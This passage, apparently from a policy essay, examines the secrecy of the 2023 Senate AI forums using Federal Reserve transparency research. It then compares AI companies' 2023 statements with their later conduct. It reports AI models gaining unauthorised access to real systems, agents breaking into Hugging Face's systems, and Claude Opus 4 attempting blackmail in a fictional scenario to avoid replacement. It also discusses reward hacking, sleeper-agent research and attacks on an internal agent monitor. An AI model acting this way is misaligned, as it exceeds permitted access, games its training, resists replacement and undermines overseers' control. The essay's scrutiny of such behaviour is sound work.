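Josh Hawley objected to the guests as well as the secrecy. He called the first forum "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age" and regretted that it was not a real hearing. The guests also included union leaders, civil rights leaders and critics such as Deborah Raji. But Miller estimated that around 60% of the guests came from prominent technology companies, and Julia Stoyanovich of New York University, who attended the fourth forum, was unhappy that the most visible session was not balanced.

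Others made similar complaints before the meetings began. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, wrote that this was the group to invite if staff "want pictures with tech industry AI celebrities", according to Lazzaro (2023) in *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I*. Triveni Gandhi of the software company Dataiku wanted Congress to hear from smaller firms too. Lazzaro also wrote that the meetings were "considered classified", but they can't have been legally classified, since guests later described them to reporters under their own names.

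One complaint in Lazzaro's article is that many of these executives had welcomed regulation in public while their lobbyists fought it behind closed doors. If so, the hosts were right that companies are franker in private, but the format hid the private position, which is the one voters most need to hear.

The ban on senators' questions was more defensible than its critics allowed, because if 65 senators had each taken five minutes, the questions alone would have lasted almost five and a half hours. Still, the organisers could have collected written questions without using meeting time.

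### What happened when the Federal Reserve's debates became public

Staff of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets American interest rates, had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write minutes. Members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The committee soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later did the same for new ones.

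Greenspan had warned Congress against this. Members would stop voicing "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions", he said, and the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Schumer's argument for the forums is a less developed version of this one. Because the news surprised most members and came from outside pressure, researchers can test the argument by comparing how the same people talked before and after it.

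Official votes can understate disagreement. In *The FOMC*, Meade (2005) used meeting transcripts to show that members of the Federal Open Market Committee disagreed with Greenspan's interest-rate proposals about 30% of the time in discussion but officially dissented only 7.5% of the time. Meade notes a similar gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where justices dissented in 40% of private conference votes but only 9% of published decisions.

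Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used these spoken disagreements to test Greenspan's warning. They studied 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997. At each, Greenspan proposed an interest rate before the others responded, so the researchers could record who disagreed aloud. After 1993, members disagreed aloud less often, even after accounting for economic conditions and the Fed's own inflation forecasts. Meade and Stasavage suggested that this may have let Greenspan's views dominate, in a column quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Did FOMC Transparency Lead to Overly Low Interest Rates?* (2008). They added in VoxEU that prepared statements had replaced off-the-cuff remarks and interruptions.

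Gardner and Woolley (2017), in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, thought this did not settle the matter. They argued that disagreement with Greenspan was already low, that the drop was small, and that new members happened to be more moderate. They counted sentences containing words associated with reasoning in every transcript from 1978 to 2007. The share of such sentences was 14.3% before the change and 18.6% after it, but the rise began when Greenspan became chairman in 1987. After controlling for who was chairman, they found that publication had no significant effect. However, their count does not distinguish between a member answering a colleague and one reading from a script.

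### Better prepared and less spontaneous

The most detailed study is *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018). It follows the 19 people who were members when the news broke, for four years before and four years after. In the main parts of each meeting, members first gave their views of the economy, which they had prepared over several weeks, and then reacted to Greenspan's proposal on interest rates. The table gives the average change per member after the news.

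| | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | +9.5% (borderline) | +30% |
| Separate statements | −10% (may be chance) | −16% |
| Questions asked | −2.5% (may be chance) | −29% |
| Numbers cited | +53% | +45% |

In the discussion of interest rates, a typical member went from about six statements per meeting to about five longer ones, with more figures and fewer questions. Some of the change may have come from editing, because Fed staff began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993 and may have removed short interjections. Economic conditions also changed during those years.

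Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with veterans at the same meetings. Newer members are still building their reputations, so publication should affect them more. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, once remarked that a young, career-minded president with "a family to feed" opposes the governors more mildly.

In the discussion of the economy, newcomers cited more numbers and covered a wider range of topics than before, relative to colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed. Hansen and colleagues call this *discipline*, meaning that people who expect scrutiny prepare more. In the discussion of interest rates, newcomers asked fewer questions, kept to fewer topics and were slightly less likely to use the language of dissent, which the researchers call *conformity*. The evidence for conformity is weaker, because the difference between newcomers and veterans was not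 significant when the researchers used Meade and Stasavage's measure of disagreement.

Hansen and colleagues then compared the strength of discipline and conformity by measuring how much the topics a member raised turned up later in colleagues' remarks. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, including over Greenspan, so the researchers concluded that discipline was at least as strong as conformity. But a topic can spread because it is fashionable, so this is only indirect evidence that the debate improved.

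*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026), the newest test, covers 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. After publication began, governors disagreed with the chairman about ten percentage points less often, and regional presidents about four points less. The researchers then used a mathematical model to estimate how often members recommended the right policy. They estimated that publication improved recommendations overall, helping in recessions, which were more common in the data, and hurting in booms.

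Their explanation is that members who expected publication hid their policy biases to seem competent and impartial, so some of the disagreement that disappeared was bias rather than insight. The result depends on a greatly simplified model that treats every decision as a choice between two policies and has to infer which one was right.

### From central bankers to chief executives

The most important difference is whether the people a speaker wanted to impress were in the room. When a Fed official wanted to impress politicians or a future employer, secrecy kept those people from hearing the remarks. AI executives most needed to impress the senators, who could regulate their companies and were in the room.

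In David Stasavage's 2007 model, as Iaryczower and colleagues summarise it, a speaker who cares enough about reputation will pander so much that listeners learn nothing from what the speaker says. An executive who wants senators to think well of a company has the same reason to raise a hand for regulation whether or not a camera is running.

An executive might still admit to a failed safety test, or concede that a product would destroy many jobs, if investors, customers and rivals could not hear. But rivals were at the same table on 13 September, and reporters had accounts of the discussion within hours. Unlike Fed officials before 1993, who believed that their words would stay private, the forum's guests had little reason to expect privacy, so they may have spoken almost as carefully as they would have in public.

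Fed officials also had no product to sell. The political theorist Simone Chambers has argued that public debate tempts speakers to please the crowd, while private debate lets them appeal to narrow interests they could not defend openly. Both dangers apply to the forums, but the second is more serious when the speakers represent companies seeking favourable rules. An executive who asks for a favourable rule in public has to give reasons that other people can accept, and competitors and researchers can respond to them.

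Executives' statements about catastrophic risk offer little sign that privacy made them more candid. Altman gave his strongest known warnings in public, and Musk said similar things inside and outside the forum. But admitting that AI in general is dangerous does a company little harm compared with admitting that its own model failed a test, and no account of the forum discussed here has an executive admitting such a failure.

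The discipline effect probably carries over best. An executive who knows that somebody will eventually check a claim against the company's records has a reason to get it right. The effect may be smaller than at the Fed, because chief executives already have staff to prepare their remarks.

People can feel pressure to conform even in a closed meeting. Another guest reportedly shut Max Tegmark down at a closed forum, and Schumer asked for a show of hands in front of everyone. Greenspan's habit of speaking first had a similar effect, since anyone who disagreed had to contradict the most powerful person present.

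### Closing the room and keeping no record

The FOMC has met in private both before and since 1993. The only change was whether members expected people to read their words five years later. The research therefore compares a secret transcript with one published after a delay. It does not test live broadcasting, and it does not support doing without a transcript.

Schumer's defence has the same gap. If guests speak more freely without reporters present, that is a reason to exclude reporters, but not to go without a recording. Senate committees normally have to make a transcript or recording even when they close a meeting. A sealed recording of the first forum would let a future historian count the raised hands and hear the question Schumer asked.

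The best objection to keeping a sealed record is that someone may unseal it. Fed officials thought the record of their meetings no longer existed, but Congress got it published. A company's lawyers would probably advise an executive to treat any recording as public, and the executive would then speak less candidly.

Speakers may also take their real arguments elsewhere. Calomiris (2020) argues that Fed officials came to negotiate embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. Governors cast 208 dissenting votes from 1957 to 2013, but only four came after 1993. Greenspan's authority may explain part of the drop. A former governor cited by Hansen and colleagues said that Greenspan used to visit governors individually in the week before a meeting. These visits do not explain the change in how members spoke, because Hansen and colleagues' main results grew stronger when they left the governors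 out.

For an AI executive, the equivalent is a meeting in a senator's office, where no critic is present to object and the senator need not keep notes. If publishing a transcript led executives to choose such meetings over the round table, the public would know even less, and senators would hear fewer replies to executives' claims. This is a good reason to allow some delay before publishing a transcript.

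### Four kinds of partial record

The Fed issues a statement soon after each meeting, minutes within weeks, and the full transcript after five years. Staff prepare the transcript promptly from an audio recording and let participants check it, according to the Federal Reserve. The delay can stretch to six years for some meetings because the Fed releases a calendar year of transcripts at a time and has no fixed release date, as the Kansas City Fed's *A Corollary of Accountability* explains. The Bank of England chose a delay of eight years.

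On the Fed's schedule, a transcript of the first forum would come out in September 2028, and on the Bank of England's, in 2031. Either date would suit historians but is slow for a technology that changed as much as AI did between 2023 and 2026. With a two-year delay, voters could have read the discussion in September 2025. The research does not show how people behave with so short a delay, but they would probably be more guarded than with a longer one.

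The later forums had published statements, and the hosts could easily have published some for the first one, since Murguía and Zuckerberg had both prepared texts. Published statements protect guests from being misquoted and let outsiders check a company's considered position. But they don't show how guests answered when challenged, which was supposed to be the point of meeting.

The hosts could have sent guests a draft of the Roadmap's account and printed any objections under the objectors' names. Rafael Reif, for example, could then have said whether he agreed to the spending figures that the Roadmap attributes to every attendee.

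Such a summary would understate disagreement, as the Fed's votes do, because people often sign a consensus that they argued against. It should give reasons as well as positions. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), officials who seem to differ in how much inflation they will tolerate often differ in how many jobs they think would be lost by reducing it. Similarly, two guests with the same p(doom) may have had quite different reasons for it, and a senator would need to know those reasons to choose a policy.

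Each senator could have sent each company a few written questions after the session, as committees already do after hearings, and the hosts could have published the replies. A senator could have asked, for example, whether any of a company's models had failed an internal safety test. This would have addressed Warren's complaint that senators sat in silence, without lengthening the session.

Lawyers would have drafted most of the answers, and some companies would have refused to give details on grounds of commercial secrecy, but a written refusal would also have been a record. Any senator could have sent such a letter without the hosts' help, though a company would have found it harder to ignore one that came with its invitation to the forum.

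## The 2023 statements compared with what the companies did next

Anyone can compare a dated statement from 2023 with what the company did afterwards without needing a subpoena. By December 2026, there were three years of conduct to examine. A change of course does not prove that a company or speaker lied, so the table includes the explanation each one gave.

| Speaker | 2023 statement | What had happened by December 2026 | Explanation given |
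|---|---|---|---|
| Jared Kaplan, Anthropic | Anthropic's policy implicitly requires a temporary pause in training if safety falls behind | Anthropic removed the general duty in February 2026, then chose to pause or delay some training later that year | A company that paused alone would leave less careful rivals to set the pace |
| Kaplan | Rewarding steps instead of results may be the most promising path to safe systems | Anthropic was still trying to stop its models from gaming the rewards it trained them with | The problem gets harder as models advance |
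| Kaplan | AI can automate the search for flaws in safeguards | Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had met a goal of this kind early | No change to explain |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | Governments should invest in testing AI systems | Anthropic asked Congress to pay for testing in 2025 and to make it compulsory in 2026 | The risks had become clear enough to regulate |
| Aleksander Mądry, OpenAI | OpenAI's team works on four areas of catastrophic risk | OpenAI stopped tracking one of them, persuasion, in 2025 | Rules on how people use its products suit that risk better |
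| Mądry | OpenAI will set thresholds and create an advisory body | OpenAI published both within two weeks | No change to explain |
| Mądry | OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty is to humanity | OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in 2025 | It needed to raise money on ordinary terms |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Meta would reconsider open release near superintelligence | Zuckerberg said in 2025 that Meta would be careful about what it released openly | Superintelligence would raise new safety concerns |
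| Elon Musk | AI needs a referee | Musk backed a Californian safety bill in 2024, while his own company was slow to publish a safety policy | He had long supported regulating AI |

### What became of Anthropic's duty to pause

Anthropic has issued nine versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy that Kaplan described to senators. The latest discussed here, version 3.4 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), took effect on 8 July 2026 and includes a log of every change.

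Anthropic kept the duty to pause in the first big revision of its policy, in October 2024. It relaxed several details, such as testing its models every six months instead of every three, but said it would still not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. On the policy's web page, Anthropic (2026) also lists small breaches from the first year, including a round of tests that finished three days late, which outsiders probably would not have discovered otherwise.

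The rewrite of 24 February 2026 went much further. Anthropic now separates the plans it expects to carry out regardless of what other companies do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Stopping a dangerous model until its safeguards are good enough is now mostly a recommendation. PC Gamer quoted the same "implicitly requires" sentence that Kaplan had sent to the Senate and reported that the commitment was gone.

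Anthropic's explanation is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the others "would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The reasoning is sound up to a point, since a pause by one of several equally capable companies removes only part of the risk. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. Malo Bourgon told the same Senate forum as Kaplan that voluntary policies like Anthropic's could not withstand the financial incentive to keep building. Senators who read both statements saw this objection more than two years before Anthropic accepted a version of it.

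The timing also looks suspicious. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before rewriting its policy, Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research that would have brought stricter requirements. It added that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Anthropic says in the new policy that the situation it feared, pausing alone while careless rivals continued, had not yet arisen. So it dropped the rule before having to pause under it, at a time when a pause was becoming more likely.

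Kaplan's sentence accurately described the policy in force when he wrote it, and companies can amend their own policies. But he offered it to lawmakers as a reason for confidence, and as a possible model for regulation, without mentioning that the duty might depend on what rivals did. Other readers had also taken the duty as a real promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund on the research blog of the think tank GovAI, describes the old policy as containing a commitment to pause. Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its word, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

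Some conditional duties remain. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving what it calls a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate AI research:

- It has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained before going ahead, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
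- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It must then match their safeguards before going ahead.

Neither situation looks likely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the company would seldom have clear evidence of a lasting lead. The other promise no longer holds if even one competitor is careless. In the situations between these two, which include Anthropic's own, the policy leaves pausing to the company's discretion. An April 2026 amendment clarified that Anthropic can pause whenever it sees fit, as it could without the policy.

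### The pauses that Anthropic chose

Anthropic used that freedom on 30 July 2026, when it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, because the tests required it, and reached the internet through an outside evaluator's misconfigured system.

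Mills and Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company then paused its higher-risk *reinforcement learning* on unreleased models for several weeks. In this form of training, a model tries tasks and gets rewards for success. The company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the enclosed systems in which models train. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. By the end of August it had resumed most of the training.

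This is close to the temporary halt that Kaplan described in 2023. But Anthropic paused only part of its training, and did so after the failure had occurred. It had earlier argued that it would have no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its own safeguards.

On 30 November, Amodei announced a different kind of delay, postponing the *pretraining* of Anthropic's next model from November to January. Pretraining is the initial stage, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect its *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

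He called six weeks a very substantial delay in a close race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the measure would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's researchers would keep working on everything else. Lifland thought his model slightly underestimated the effect. His organisation, the AI Futures Project, wants companies to pause AI research altogether, so he had a reason to find the measure inadequate, but his point that research would continue does not depend on his model.

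A smaller-sounding promise in the same essay may matter more. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Lifland calculated that keeping this up would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares the offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

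Amodei still opposes a general halt, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He adds in brackets that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition depends on what the company's leaders believe, whereas the 2023 condition for a pause was a failure to meet written standards, which an outsider might have disputed.

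Kaplan had also hoped that policies like Anthropic's would start a "race to the top", in which companies competed on safety. This partly happened, as Clark told a House committee in June 2025 that all the leading American laboratories had published policies on testing their models for dangerous capabilities. Amodei still believes in the idea, and says he asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. But Anthropic's stated reason for weakening its own policy was that the least careful developers determine how fast everyone goes.

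### Rewarding steps or rewarding results

Kaplan's claim about process-oriented learning was a research judgement, not a promise, but later events can still show whether his worry about rewarding systems only for results was justified.

By 2026, Anthropic acknowledged *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as its developers intended, as one of its safety problems. In its assessment of that summer's security incidents, Anthropic wrote that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance. One of the tests it added afterwards is a hacking exercise that a setup mistake has made impossible to solve by permitted methods. A model that has learned to pursue only the result has a reason to leave the permitted systems and look for the answer elsewhere.

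Anthropic repaired or removed the training exercises that encouraged bad behaviour. These fixes kept reward-based training in place, and nothing in its account suggests it planned to switch to the method Kaplan had favoured. The incidents support his concern about rewarding results, but they don't show that his alternative would have worked. Nobody has demonstrated that a model trained only on approved steps could compete at long programming tasks, which customers pay for.

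The result of Kaplan's plan to study deception in small models, so that Anthropic could anticipate it in larger ones, is clearer. The company did some of this work and published a 2024 paper on "sleeper agents", models trained to hide harmful behaviour. But after the 2026 incidents it admitted that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

More came of his hopes for automated red-teaming. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company met a goal due by January 2027. It had built an automated system at least as good at finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards as the outside participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays people for finding flaws. Anthropic judged the result itself, but it had published the goal and the method of comparison eight months earlier.

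### Clark's call for government testing

Anthropic has followed Clark's central request to the Security Council, that governments learn to test AI systems, more consistently than its other 2023 positions. In August 2024 the company signed a voluntary agreement with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), under which government specialists examine its models before release. According to *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025), the agreement left Anthropic with "full autonomy" over whether and when to release them, so it gave officials no power to act on what they learned.

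Clark testified to the House select committee on competition with China in June 2025. He asked Congress to fund more federal testing at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for national security risks and for systems acting against their makers' intentions. He also gave test results of a kind that would have been very useful in 2023. On a set of tests about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, the latest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored about 22 out of 100, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored over 80. Of 24 worrying questions about biological weapons, DeepSeek's model refused 4 and two Claude models refused 13 and 12.

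Clark presented these figures as a warning about China. They also show that Anthropic's own models were far better at the dangerous material and declined to answer roughly half of the questions.

Critics had complained in the meantime that Clark played down the risk of misaligned AI when speaking to policymakers. Their main example was the Hill and Valley Forum in May 2024, where Senator Cory Booker asked him an open question about his priorities. Clark answered that he wanted the government to succeed in using AI, and wanted tests to keep companies from releasing technology that could help hostile groups. Otherwise, he thought the country could mostly rely on existing law. He did not mention extinction or loss of control.

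The complaint is fair about that answer and about the Security Council speech, which had also kept to misuse and unpredictability, but it fits the 2025 testimony less well. Clark told the House committee that Claude Opus 4, in a fictional scenario, had sometimes tried to blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, and that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly. Kaplan had given senators no example of such behaviour. Clark then used the example to argue for beating China, saying of such risks that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China." Thirteen months later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems.

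Anthropic asked legislators for more during the same period. It supported state laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures, including California's SB 53 in 2025. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed requiring the most powerful models to be tested by qualified outsiders for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. It also called for government power to block models that posed unacceptable risks, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft. By November, Amodei wanted that power to cover training and internal use as well as public release.

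Amodei explained the change by saying that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so an early law might have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real dangers. He said disclosure rules would produce the evidence for better laws. Clark had warned against "grand policy ideas" without measurements in 2023, so Anthropic did not invent this explanation afterwards. The drawback of the approach was delay. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had asked senators for compulsory proof of safety in 2023, but Anthropic arrived at something similar only after its models had become, in Amodei's words, tools of "global and national strategic consequence".

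The company also acted against its commercial interest in lighter regulation in June 2026, when it asked Congress not to override state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal law, as American Bazaar (2026) reported. President Trump wanted federal law to replace the state rules.

American Bazaar also reported that the US government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist because the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Many people would approve of both refusals. But a private company was deciding what a democratic government could do with the most capable systems, which is the kind of leverage Clark had told the Council no company should have alone.

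### OpenAI's framework and its duty to humanity

Mądry's promises were vague enough that OpenAI could keep most of them quickly. It published the first version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, twelve days after the forum, so Mądry could probably have told senators most of what it contained. The framework set the thresholds missing from his statement. OpenAI would not release a model that still scored "high" in any risk area after safeguards, and would not continue developing one that scored "critical". A Safety Advisory Group would make recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate would normally decide, and the board could reverse the decision.

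The regular reports are harder to check. He described them as a way for the Preparedness team to help OpenAI plan ahead, so they were presumably internal. OpenAI publishes some test results when it releases a model, but outsiders can't tell whether the team writes the regular reports or whether anyone acts on them. Mądry left the post in July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to other research.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised the framework and removed persuasion from the risks it tracks, though senators had heard it listed among four catastrophic risks sixteen months earlier. The company said its usage rules and the instructions it gives its models were better ways to handle persuasion. The change can be defended, because a threshold for a political message is much harder to define than one for a pathogen. OpenAI kept biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks on the list and moved nuclear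 and radiological threats to a lower tier. It also replaced model autonomy with a category for AI that improves itself and several narrower research topics.

The same revision let OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI said publicly that it was doing so. Anthropic adopted the same argument from competition ten months later. Neither company had mentioned it in its statement to the Senate.

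Events in 2026 tested Mądry's wish to replace hypothetical scenarios with measurement and forecasting. OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Mills and Sabin reported. OpenAI later disclosed that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It then cut off live internet access during frontier training and began requiring one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

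These pauses delayed the company's work, but like Anthropic's in the summer, they followed failures that forecasting should ideally have prevented. Accidents triggered the changes in training, whereas a senator reading Mądry's statement in 2023 would have expected measured thresholds to trigger them.

The sentence about a fiduciary duty to humanity came almost word for word from OpenAI's 2018 charter, written when a non-profit controlled the whole organisation. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and about a quarter of the shares. OpenAI said that to raise the money its mission required, it needed a structure investors would recognise.

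Under an agreement with Delaware's attorney general, the directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. This requirement is firmer than anything Mądry cited. In other decisions, they may also consider profit, and under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how the directors balance profit against the mission.

### Musk, Zuckerberg and the raised hands

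Musk's call for a referee committed him to nothing, so the only question is whether he acted as though he believed it. In August 2024 he publicly supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to test for catastrophic risks and made them liable for some failures. He said the decision was tough and would upset some people, and that he had advocated regulating AI for more than twenty years. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that Congress should set such rules. The governor vetoed it.

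xAI, which Musk founded in 2023 and which makes the chatbot Grok, published a draft safety framework in February 2025 but missed its own deadline for finishing it. That July it released Grok 4 without the safety report that its leading rivals usually publish with a new model. Researchers at other laboratories criticised the omission, and xAI published a report the following month. These delays do not prove that Musk's support for regulation was insincere, but xAI could have published both documents on time without a law requiring it.

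The SB 1047 dispute is further evidence that the show of hands on 13 September settled little. Musk and Altman both attended, but eleven months later they took opposite sides on the first major bill to regulate AI. Altman had told reporters before the forum that the government needed to lead. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, he said it would be disastrous to require government approval before companies could release powerful models. These views are compatible if federal leadership does not include licensing.

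Zuckerberg came close to keeping his word. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". His remarks for the forum had described almost exactly this condition and this response. We can compare the two only because his staff released the text of those remarks.

Most of what people said on 13 September cannot be compared with what the companies did next. Attendees said Clark raised a concern about open-source AI, but the leak doesn't include his wording, so it is impossible to tell whether he was warning about Chinese models, Meta's Llama or open release in general. His 2025 figures on DeepSeek, which gives its models away, therefore can't reliably be treated as a follow-up to that concern.

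### Outside evaluators at work inside the companies

Comparing public statements with public conduct cannot detect a company that privately does something other than what it says. In late 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders examine them from the inside. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. SecureBio and Accenture were also working as evaluators. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

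Anthropic said it aimed to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. That gap is similar to the "information advantage" over governments that Clark had described in 2023. The arrangement narrows it for a few chosen specialists, who can then tell the public what they concluded but can't always explain why.

The main limitation is how much outside evaluators can disclose. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had negotiated the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know whether they are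 being asked to take those findings on trust.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Under Anthropic's policy, a doubling in the rate of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation is one sign of a "highly capable" model. The policy's remaining conditional duties to delay could then apply.

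METR and Anthropic use different definitions of a doubling. METR compared one year with the one before, on tasks with clear goals. Anthropic's threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole, uses a baseline from before AI contributed much to research, and requires signs that the acceleration will continue. Anthropic had revised its definition in July, explaining that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". Most of the evidence is redacted, so the public has to rely on METR and Anthropic to judge whether the company was near the threshold.

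METR has also reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of the company's own models. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents for misbehaviour, and found several new weaknesses. No statement to the 2023 forums contained anything comparable, because no company would volunteer the weaknesses in its own defences.

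The 2026 policy has a much weaker duty to pause than the one Kaplan described, but it requires considerably more checking, including an annual outside review of whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. Anthropic must also commission a full external review if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the report's redactions would prevent readers from judging its conclusions. Anthropic's leaders decide whether both conditions are met, and the company chooses the reviewers with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps select the board.

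Evaluators can also testify. Chris Painter of METR has already given the Senate testimony on incidents involving AI agents. A committee could subpoena an embedded evaluator as it could an executive, and a confidentiality agreement would not normally excuse the evaluator from answering. Senators could then question someone who had seen the test results and did not work for the company.
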